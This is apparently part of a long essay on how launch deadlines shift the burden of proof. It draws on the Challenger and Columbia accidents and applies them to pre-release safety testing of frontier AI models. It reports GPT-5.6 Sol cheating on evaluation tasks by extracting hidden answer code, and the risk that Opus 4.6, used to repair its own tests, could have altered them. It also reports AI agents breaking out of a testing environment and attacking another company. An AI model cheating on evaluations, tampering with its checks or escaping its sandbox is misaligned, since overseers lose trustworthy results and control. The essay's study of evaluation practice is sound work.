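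How senior people behave may matter more than how far they outrank their colleagues. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites research in which the main predictor of whether staff felt safe to speak up was how inclusive the senior doctor on the ward round was, with no significant difference between professions. The review also describes junior clinicians who stopped speaking up after a reprimand. Evaluators who see a respected colleague object and be overruled may also learn to keep quiet, even if nobody reprimands them. That would add to what Park called a climate of silence.

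Training in speaking up can help people who hesitate to object, but it can't make a manager accept their objections. In 1986, engineers objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger, but their managers overruled them in a dispute over how much proof the engineers needed to stop the launch.

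## How the burden of proof shifts before a launch

The Challenger dispute was about O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and its outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. Early in a project, the people who want to launch usually have to show that the system is safe. As the date approaches, anyone who objects may have to show that it is unsafe. If the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so the same ambiguous result can stop a launch early in the project but not close to the launch date.

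### One set of evidence, three rules

Suppose, as in the earlier signal detection example, that one model in ten is dangerous and that the evaluator's full set of tests has a d′ of 2. If a model scores x, the odds that it is dangerous are (1/9) × exp(2x − 2). The decision at those odds depends on the rule.

| Rule | Score that stops the launch | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
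| Launch only if the chance of danger is below 5% | 0.63 | 92% | 27% |
| Stop only if danger is more likely than not | 2.10 | 46% | 2% |
| Stop only if danger is at least 95% likely | 3.57 | 6% | under 0.1% |

Requiring proof of safety gives almost the same results as the best policy in the original example, where missing a dangerous model was 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Requiring near-certain proof of danger lets through 94 of every 100 dangerous models, even though the tests are just as good and nobody has misread them.

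Halving the number of tests widens the gap. A developer that demands proof of safety would still stop 89 per cent of dangerous models, while one that demands near-certain proof of danger would stop about 0.2 per cent.

Sometimes the person objecting to a launch should bear the burden of proof. Nobody can prove that a rocket or a model is perfectly safe, and a company that required such proof would never launch anything. But who bears the burden should depend on how bad it would be to launch an unsafe system compared with delaying a safe one, and which of those errors is worse rarely changes in the last two weeks before a launch.

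The burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding to shift it. NASA held a flight readiness review about two weeks before each shuttle launch, and contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. An engineer with a doubt could withhold a signature before the review, but afterwards had to overturn a conclusion that everyone had signed. A requirement to rule out a dangerous capability puts the burden on those who want to release a model, but only if people still apply it that way once a draft system card lists the model as below the threshold.

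### The evening of 27 January 1986

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built Challenger's boosters in sections and sealed each joint with two O-rings, the second as a backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces long passages of testimony about the night before the launch, when engineers and managers at three sites argued by telephone.

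Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold, with 26°F (−3°C) forecast for the planned launch time. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards, Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at the company, had seen jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Cold rubber is harder and slower to fill a gap, and Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

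But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

The engineers' charts didn't compare damaged and undamaged joints across all the earlier flights. Temperature seems to make little difference if you look only at the flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage and found a clear pattern. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The commission drew the dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger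 than it was. Even this comparison couldn't show that a joint would fail at 26°F, because no shuttle had flown at a temperature close to that.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the backup seal would hold. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April. Earlier that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

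Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that an O-ring could still seal after losing three times as much material as in the worst previous case, and that the backup O-ring was in position. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

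Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening the burden of proof was reversed, and he didn't realise it until several days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong, since five of the seals held on launch day.

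Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, made an argument that would have kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, where it normally lay. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but he understood that the boosters had been qualified only down to 40°F, and he asked how anyone could accept a launch below that. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours, however cold the air was. He was in effect asking NASA who had shown that the joints worked at 26°F, which didn't require anyone to predict a failure.

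The final say belonged to NASA officials more senior than those on the call. The commission asked four of them, including the launch director, and all said they hadn't known that Thiokol had objected. Mulloy telephoned one of the four, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings, an issue he considered resolved at his level. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

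### Pressure on the night or years of acceptance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards. On this account, better communication and less pressure might have saved the crew.

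The sociologist Diane Vaughan put more weight on the preceding years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people gradually accept something the design was never supposed to allow. The O-rings weren't meant to erode, but when they did, engineers analysed the damage and found a margin of safety. The shuttle flew again, and the successful flight became part of the case for the next one. In Vaughan's view, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

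Some of the commission's own evidence supports her. In July 1985, after a backup O-ring had eroded, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night, taken unchanged from an earlier presentation, set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

Vaughan's account also helps explain how a good habit could do harm. Marshall's managers routinely demanded hard data from contractors and attacked weak arguments. This made flights safer when contractors were arguing for a launch, but it also made a launch harder to stop when a contractor argued against it.

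The two explanations overlap more than people sometimes suggest. The Rogers Commission described managers who at first didn't see that the joint was faulty, later didn't repair it, and eventually accepted the danger of flying with it. The difference between the explanations matters most when choosing a remedy. Even if the telephone call had been calmer, the people on it would already have spent years accepting damage to the joint. But that acceptance alone doesn't explain why, between 9 and 11 p.m., Thiokol's managers went from recommending against the launch to recommending it.

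The testimony also has limits, because the witnesses spoke after seven people had died and all had reasons to present their own part favourably. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final discussion as rational and unemotional. Mason said that Hardy's remark about being appalled had made little difference to him, and Hardy said that nobody had been prevented from speaking. Boisjoly, by contrast, felt that throughout the meeting the engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous.

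### Columbia and the "mandatory need"

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same reversal of the burden of proof, this time while the shuttle was in orbit.

NASA's original design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed debris, but it shed foam on most flights. Large pieces came off one area, the left bipod ramp, on about one flight in ten. Managers came to regard the damage as something to repair between flights and described familiar cases as "in-family", meaning within past experience.

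In October 2002, foam from the ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. A group that analysed launch photographs recommended treating the foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which NASA had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Managers declined, the first time they had done so for a known foam loss from this area. They instead asked for a study due after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well.

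Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, photographic analysts saw that foam had struck the wing and asked for pictures of it from military telescopes or satellites. Over the next few days, engineers assessing the damage made two more requests by separate routes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None of them reported one, and she never asked the engineers analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

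The engineers then heard that managers would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked the engineers what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to find out whether it was. The board concluded that managers had required them to prove the shuttle unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it safe.

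Without images, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. It predicted that the foam had gone deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. They discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in tests. But the foam was about 400 times as large as the pieces in those tests. They reported that their analysis, with all its uncertainties, didn't show a threat to the flight. Engineers at the briefing felt that managers had taken this as proof that there was no threat. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

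### What a date a year away can explain

A deadline for the International Space Station affected the whole shuttle fleet, including Columbia, which wasn't going to the station. NASA had promised to launch a component called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, and it feared losing political support if it was late. Meeting that date meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left and managers estimated that Node 2 would be a month or two late, but NASA didn't change the official target.

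Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal, and the board believed the workforce. The board also found that most of the questions about the foam from Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, concerned the next shuttle flight. NASA might have to delay that flight if its reasons for flying with foam loss proved unsound, and Ham had privately called those reasons "lousy".

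The board was more careful about whether the pressure had changed any particular decision. It found that the countdown "may have begun to influence" managers, including when they considered the October foam strike, but it couldn't show that they would have ordered images if the date had been a year later. They already believed that foam was harmless, and according to notes from the time, Ham said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. NASA had first classed foam damage as an accepted risk in 1992, nine years before it chose the Node 2 date. So the deadline can't have led NASA to start treating foam damage as normal, although it gave managers a reason not to stop.

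The board's support for Vaughan's theory isn't entirely independent. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. The volume also describes her idea of "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's layers stop important information from reaching the people who need it. NASA has since set up an independent technical authority and a formal process for dissent.

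An AI evaluator could easily be asked to show the equivalent of a "mandatory need" before investigating a concern. Suppose an evaluator sees a hint of sabotage in a few transcripts and asks for a week of computing time to look for more. If the project manager approves the request only when the danger has already been demonstrated, the evaluator will probably never demonstrate it, because finding the evidence requires the computing time.

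### Being lucky and being right

Normalization depends on how people interpret near-misses. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). NASA staff, contractors and students read about a manager who had made questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission, such as not investigating a possible design flaw because time was short. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be favourably aligned with the Sun. In a third, the alignment was unfavourable and the spacecraft was lost.

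Although the manager had made the same decisions in each case, participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both more highly than the one whose spacecraft was lost. An organisation that promotes people on this basis will reward those who skip checks, as long as no failure follows.

In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive it in dangerous weather. Those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive, apparently because the risk felt smaller to them.

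Near misses can also make people more careful. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon distinguished near misses that look like proof of resilience from those that look like disasters that almost happened. In hurricane scenarios, people who saw clear signs of how close the damage had come were more likely to protect themselves. Soot behind an O-ring could be described either way, as evidence that the seal worked or that hot gas had already passed the first barrier. None of these experiments varied how close a launch was, so they can't show that a deadline encourages people to choose the comforting description.

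Surviving a risk is some evidence that it is small, but usually weaker evidence than people think. In October 2002, the case for flying with foam loss included three known flights on which the ramp had shed foam without serious damage. Even if the true chance of disaster after such a loss had been 63 per cent, NASA would have had about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster all three times (0.37³). Mulloy's 24 successful flights were likewise just about compatible with a 12 per cent chance of disaster on each. A short run of successes can therefore rule out very little, although these figures are extreme possibilities rather than estimates.

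The same arithmetic applies to a developer that has released three models with the same worrying test result and seen no harm. Its evidence may be even weaker than NASA's, because NASA could check its recovered boosters for soot, whereas a developer may never learn that a model nearly helped someone carry out an attack. Each new model is also usually more capable than the last, so the fourth may be dangerous in a way that the first three were not. Pointing out that the previous model gave the same result is useful only if someone investigated why.

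### The launches that nobody investigates

Knowing how a story ended makes the ending seem more predictable. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. The night before Challenger's launch, temperature was one of several possible explanations for the soot. Anyone who reads about the launch today knows that temperature mattered, so it seems obvious which flights the engineers should have put on a chart.

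A second objection raised before the same launch helps correct for this. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. On the morning of 28 January, its representatives told NASA they couldn't assure the agency that flying was safe, because nobody had launched in such conditions. A Rockwell vice president later said that he was normally asked to prove that the shuttle was safe, and this time he couldn't. NASA officials didn't take Rockwell's statement that morning as a recommendation to stop, and NASA's own engineers calculated that the ice wouldn't hit the orbiter.

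The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch questionable and found that NASA appeared to have reversed the burden of proof here too. But the ice Rockwell had warned about played no part in the accident. If the O-rings had held, hardly anyone would remember the warning, and those who did might well cite it as excessive caution.

Researchers would need many such cases to learn how often a reversed burden of proof leads to disaster. Hardy testified that the argument over the O-rings was much like the discussions before many earlier flights. If he was right, NASA had probably overruled other worried engineers and launched safely, but no commission took testimony about those discussions. The two accidents show in unusual detail how the burden of proof can shift without the people involved noticing, but not how common the shift is or how many overruled objections were mistaken.

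AI developers could collect the missing cases more easily than NASA could, because some release several models a year. Before each release, a developer could record every serious objection and the objector's evidence, then later add what the company learned. It would have to keep these records for the releases that went well too, when people have the least reason to look at them.

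## Testing for dangerous capabilities in the last weeks before release

Outside evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks with an AI model before its developer releases it, and they have sometimes had three days. A release date that close could change how they interpret a borderline result, as deadlines may have done for some drug reviewers. It could also cause mistakes by leaving too little time to test the model properly. Developers and evaluators have published a fair amount about how little time there is, but almost nothing about how people's judgment changes as the release approaches.

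### How long outside evaluators get

Developers often don't disclose how long they gave outside evaluators. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects publicly reported cases, mostly from system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong, but the entry on the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) testing Opus 4.6 matches what Anthropic published.

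The table combines part of that list with two later models. METR is a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo Research in deception. US CAISI is the American counterpart of UK AISI.

| Date | Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
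| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
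| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | One week |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR (2026) published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol without saying how long the work took. The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These cases were not chosen to be representative, so evaluators of other models may have had much more or much less time than the table shows. All the disclosed periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most serious risks.

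The table doesn't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release, and Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said greater access than usual had allowed a more meaningful evaluation. UK AISI's time fell from eight days to three working days between two Claude models that Anthropic launched ten weeks apart.

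The two shortest periods were for alignment assessments. UK AISI checked whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in Astra. The teams in the table that clearly tested for dangerous capabilities had between six days and three weeks. That's still short, but it would be wrong to quote "three days" as the usual time for testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

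Testing just before a release also leaves little time to act on the results. UK AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days, until about Thursday 20 November. Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. METR gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release and finished testing o1-preview three days before that model's release. To investigate an alarming result properly, a developer would probably have had to postpone the launch.

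Developers' own evaluators usually have more time than outside teams. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before publishing the system card. The number of days is only a rough guide to how much testing an outside team can do. In its three days with Astra, two of them with a fast connection, Apollo ran one simulated task 30,000 times. A few days can be ample time to repeat an existing test but far too little to develop a new one, which is partly why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

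### What evaluators and former staff describe

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months of testing for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

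The contrast is probably real but may be exaggerated. The six months seem to cover the whole testing effort for GPT-4, while the days are what particular people had. The newspaper's report also covered o3, on which METR spent two or three weeks. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can remove a lot of waiting, but it helps less when a test depends on a biologist reading the model's answers or on somebody thinking of a new question.

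More than a year later, some evaluators made much the same complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), saying they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, linked these problems to companies granting access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."

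METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates this dependence. Its staff signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR said it had an informal understanding that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under such an arrangement, even an honest evaluator may hesitate to tell the company in launch week that it should delay the release.

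In October 2026, David Robinson explained in an essay for The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He wanted AI companies to copy the slow planning and layers of backup at nuclear power plants.

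OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, but it didn't dispute that the company moves quickly.

People who resign or speak to reporters are more likely to be dissatisfied than those who don't, although Robinson had seen far more launches than most critics. Everyone in these accounts describes a shortage of time, computing power or care, but no one identifies a particular result that an evaluator would have interpreted differently if the launch had been later.

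### Why hurried tests tend to find too little

Evaluators who have too little time will probably underestimate a model's abilities more often than they overestimate them. One clear success shows that a model can do something, but a few failures don't show that it can't. If a model fails a task in all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent by the usual 95 per cent standard, because a model that succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 failures, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. Even that might not be low enough, since someone who tried 100 times with a 1 per cent success rate would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The usage limits that testers described to Axios therefore make failed attacks less reassuring.

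Evaluators also have to find the tools, instructions and division of labour that bring out a model's best performance, which is harder than repeating a test and takes skilled people a while. Opus 4.6 is a good example. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one.

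Opus 4.6's best speed-up was 190-fold with the standard set-up and 427-fold with an experimental one. An evaluator who had time only for the standard set-up would have concluded that the model fell slightly short of a day's expert work, when it could do more than a week's. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that the available tools limited the model's performance more than its own abilities did.

Evaluators can allow for such surprises by adding a safety margin. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR estimated an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might do in the following six months and asked whether even that would be dangerous. This works well for a model far below a capability threshold, but once a model is close to the threshold, a generous margin will put it over, and someone has to decide whether to shrink the margin or accept the result.

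Tests also sometimes overestimate a model's capabilities because the model cheats. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" (the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time), the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
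|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

This is a real version of the earlier hacking example, in which a few doubtful successes moved a model across the line. Here, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, entirely because of how people classify the same attempts. METR counts cheating as failure, and because that is its standard rule, it is protected from the suspicion that it chose the rule after seeing the results. Even so, METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

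METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable use of the evidence it had, but an argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that breaks it, which is the kind of model evaluators most need to catch. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview's gains were above the trend.

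### The rule-out for Opus 4.6

The research on deadlines, unfinished projects and the burden of proof suggests that evaluators close to a launch date will look harder for flaws in an alarming result than in a reassuring one. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 is useful for checking this because the company published some of its first answers as well as its final ones.

The benchmarks were no longer enough to rule out that the model had reached the AI research threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was more than a 50 per cent chance that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

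Anthropic then contacted all five people who had given the more alarming answers. Several had said other things that conflicted with those answers, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or, on reflection, judged the model less capable. Anthropic gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

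It described no follow-up with the other 11. If there was none, the count could only go down, because an employee who had said "unlikely" after imagining a harder standard than the survey intended would have had no chance to correct the mistake. Several respondents reported that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, and sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in under a day with some human guidance. If any of them were among the 11, their answers deserved a second look as well.

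The five may also have changed their minds partly because someone asked about their answers. An employee who learns that the company wants to discuss their unusual answer may start to doubt it, especially if most colleagues disagree. Anthropic could have tested this by asking all 16 the clarified question in the same words.

The follow-up may not have decided the outcome. Anthropic had not set how many positive answers would prevent a rule-out, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many of them, across most or all areas of its work. Without a set number, nobody can now tell whether five out of 16 would have been enough.

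Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. The company noted that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model don't know it well. The new group reported a median productivity gain of 100 per cent, lower than in previous surveys. The change is defensible, but it makes the answers hard to compare with those about earlier models.

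Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that near-future models would very probably be able to cross it. It had already warned, when it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, that such judgments were becoming harder. In April 2026 it concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed a revised version of the threshold, which is met if AI has compressed two years of progress into one.

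Anthropic's confidence fell from model to model while its verdict stayed the same. This would happen if the models were getting steadily closer to a threshold they hadn't reached, but also if evaluators were accepting slightly weaker evidence each time, much as NASA did with foam. Anthropic recognises this danger elsewhere in the Opus 4.6 assessment. It refused to base a strong rule-out on one set of biology questions, partly because of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual improvement hides the crossing of a threshold.

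Anthropic had little to lose by concluding that its model had crossed the AI research threshold. Crossing it would have required a security standard that Anthropic already met and a written argument that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic prepared a report on those risks anyway. It therefore had little reason to distort the evidence, so the case supports the prediction less strongly than the survey alone would suggest. However, Anthropic planned to publish the report only after the launch, too late for an outside critic to affect the decision.

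### Repairing the tests with the model under test

Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had Opus 4.6 repair the testing software and analyse its own test results. If the model had been working against its developers, it could have altered the tests meant to reveal this.

Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant, because it believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since that finding presumably relied in part on tests that the model had helped to repair, although outside teams had also run their own tests.

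The first reason would justify less testing of any model trained in the same way, so it is weak evidence that this particular test was sound. Anthropic raised the problem itself and said it was working on remedies. It warned that, while development schedules remain compressed, teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Time pressure can damage the evidence before anyone interprets it. Even an impartial evaluator who would gladly delay the launch might ask the model to fix a broken test because no human could do it by morning. This is a separate problem from reading a doubtful result too kindly. The disclosure is also a small counterexample to the mum effect, since someone reported an embarrassing fact in a document that the company then published.

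### The tests that drop out

When time is short, evaluators have to choose which tests to run, and those that could force a delay may be among the first they drop. This can happen even if nobody is trying to avoid bad news. In the earlier sunk-cost example, a $40 million delay was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 5 per cent, so evaluators who put it at 4 per cent would not think the delay worthwhile.

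One more test would raise an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. It would therefore raise an alarm 12.8 per cent of the time, and after an alarm the chance of danger would be 25 per cent. A delay would then prevent $200 million of expected harm (0.25 × 0.8 × $1 billion). Before anyone runs the test, it is worth

0.128 × ($200 million − $40 million) ≈ $20 million,

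but only if the company would really delay after an alarm. If everyone knows that the date won't move, the test is worth nothing to this launch, whatever it might find. An evaluator with two days left would sensibly spend them on something else, such as checking a filter that the company could still adjust.

The Financial Times report gives a possible example of a dropped test. OpenAI had said it would check for misuse by fine-tuning its models (training them further on specialised material) to see what a determined attacker could get from them. According to The Decoder's summary, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, the company said that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI responded that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning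 and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

These tests need special data, more training and outside experts, so cost could explain the gap as well as fear of the results could. The same is true of the hacking tests that Axios describes. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, which would require serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The most informative tests are often the slowest and most expensive, so it is hard to infer a motive when a test is missing.

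Tests can also stop being useful. Anthropic decided to drop some of the AI research benchmarks on which Opus 4.6 had passed the limit, because they could no longer help rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. That is sensible if a high score doesn't prove much, but an evaluator who believes a later model has crossed the threshold will have fewer numbers to cite and will depend more on colleagues' impressions. In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge in one public set when allowed 30 attempts at each. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking skills, however, so no score would have required stronger safeguards.

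Developers rarely publish which planned tests they didn't run, or the order in which they ran the others. Until they do, the main support for this prediction will be the arithmetic.

### Releases that developers restricted or held back

Several decisions went against the apparent commercial interest. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. The prediction implies that Anthropic would have been less cautious when the evidence was ambiguous.

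Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it to a small number of partners for defensive work instead of releasing it generally. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required it to restrict the release.

OpenAI had strong evidence for its "Critical" cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level. According to The Next Web (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI slowed the release because of Astra's cyber capabilities. The released model refuses to write working demonstrations of attacks, and business customers can't use it until an administrator switches it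 on.

OpenAI had also acted before it was sure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that preliminary evidence of Astra's abilities led the company to tighten internal security. OpenAI says it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements until the work complied. A few weeks earlier, its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. That may have made OpenAI more willing to believe that the next model was dangerous, just as food inspectors were stricter after visiting a business with a poor record.

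These decisions show that a company with a launch in view does not always explain away a danger. They are weaker evidence of how companies treat ambiguous results, because only Claude Opus 4 and the early restrictions on Astra clearly involved such results. The hacking results for Mythos Preview and the final version of Astra were dramatic, and a developer that ignored them would have risked a public disaster traceable to it.

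In every case, too, the company had less drastic options than postponing the model, such as adding filters, limiting the customers or tightening security. In the signal detection model, such options make a false alarm less harmful, so a company should be willing to act on weaker evidence. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public was the most expensive choice, yet even then Anthropic's partners could use it. On the less dramatic question of AI research, Anthropic judged that the same model was below the threshold, though it was less confident than ever before. This fits the idea that companies act on clear warnings and give themselves the benefit of the doubt on unclear ones, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

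### A shortage of time or a change of standard

Evaluators are clearly short of time. The system cards, evaluators' reports and interviews don't measure whether a close launch date also makes evaluators judge the same result more leniently, and no published study of AI evaluators seems to have measured this. The evidence for that effect still comes from drug reviewers, pilots and students working with hypothetical companies.

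The two problems are hard to tell apart from the outside because both make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator would underestimate Opus 4.6 if they didn't have time to find the better set-up for the kernel task, or if they found it but dismissed the 427-fold speed-up as a fluke.

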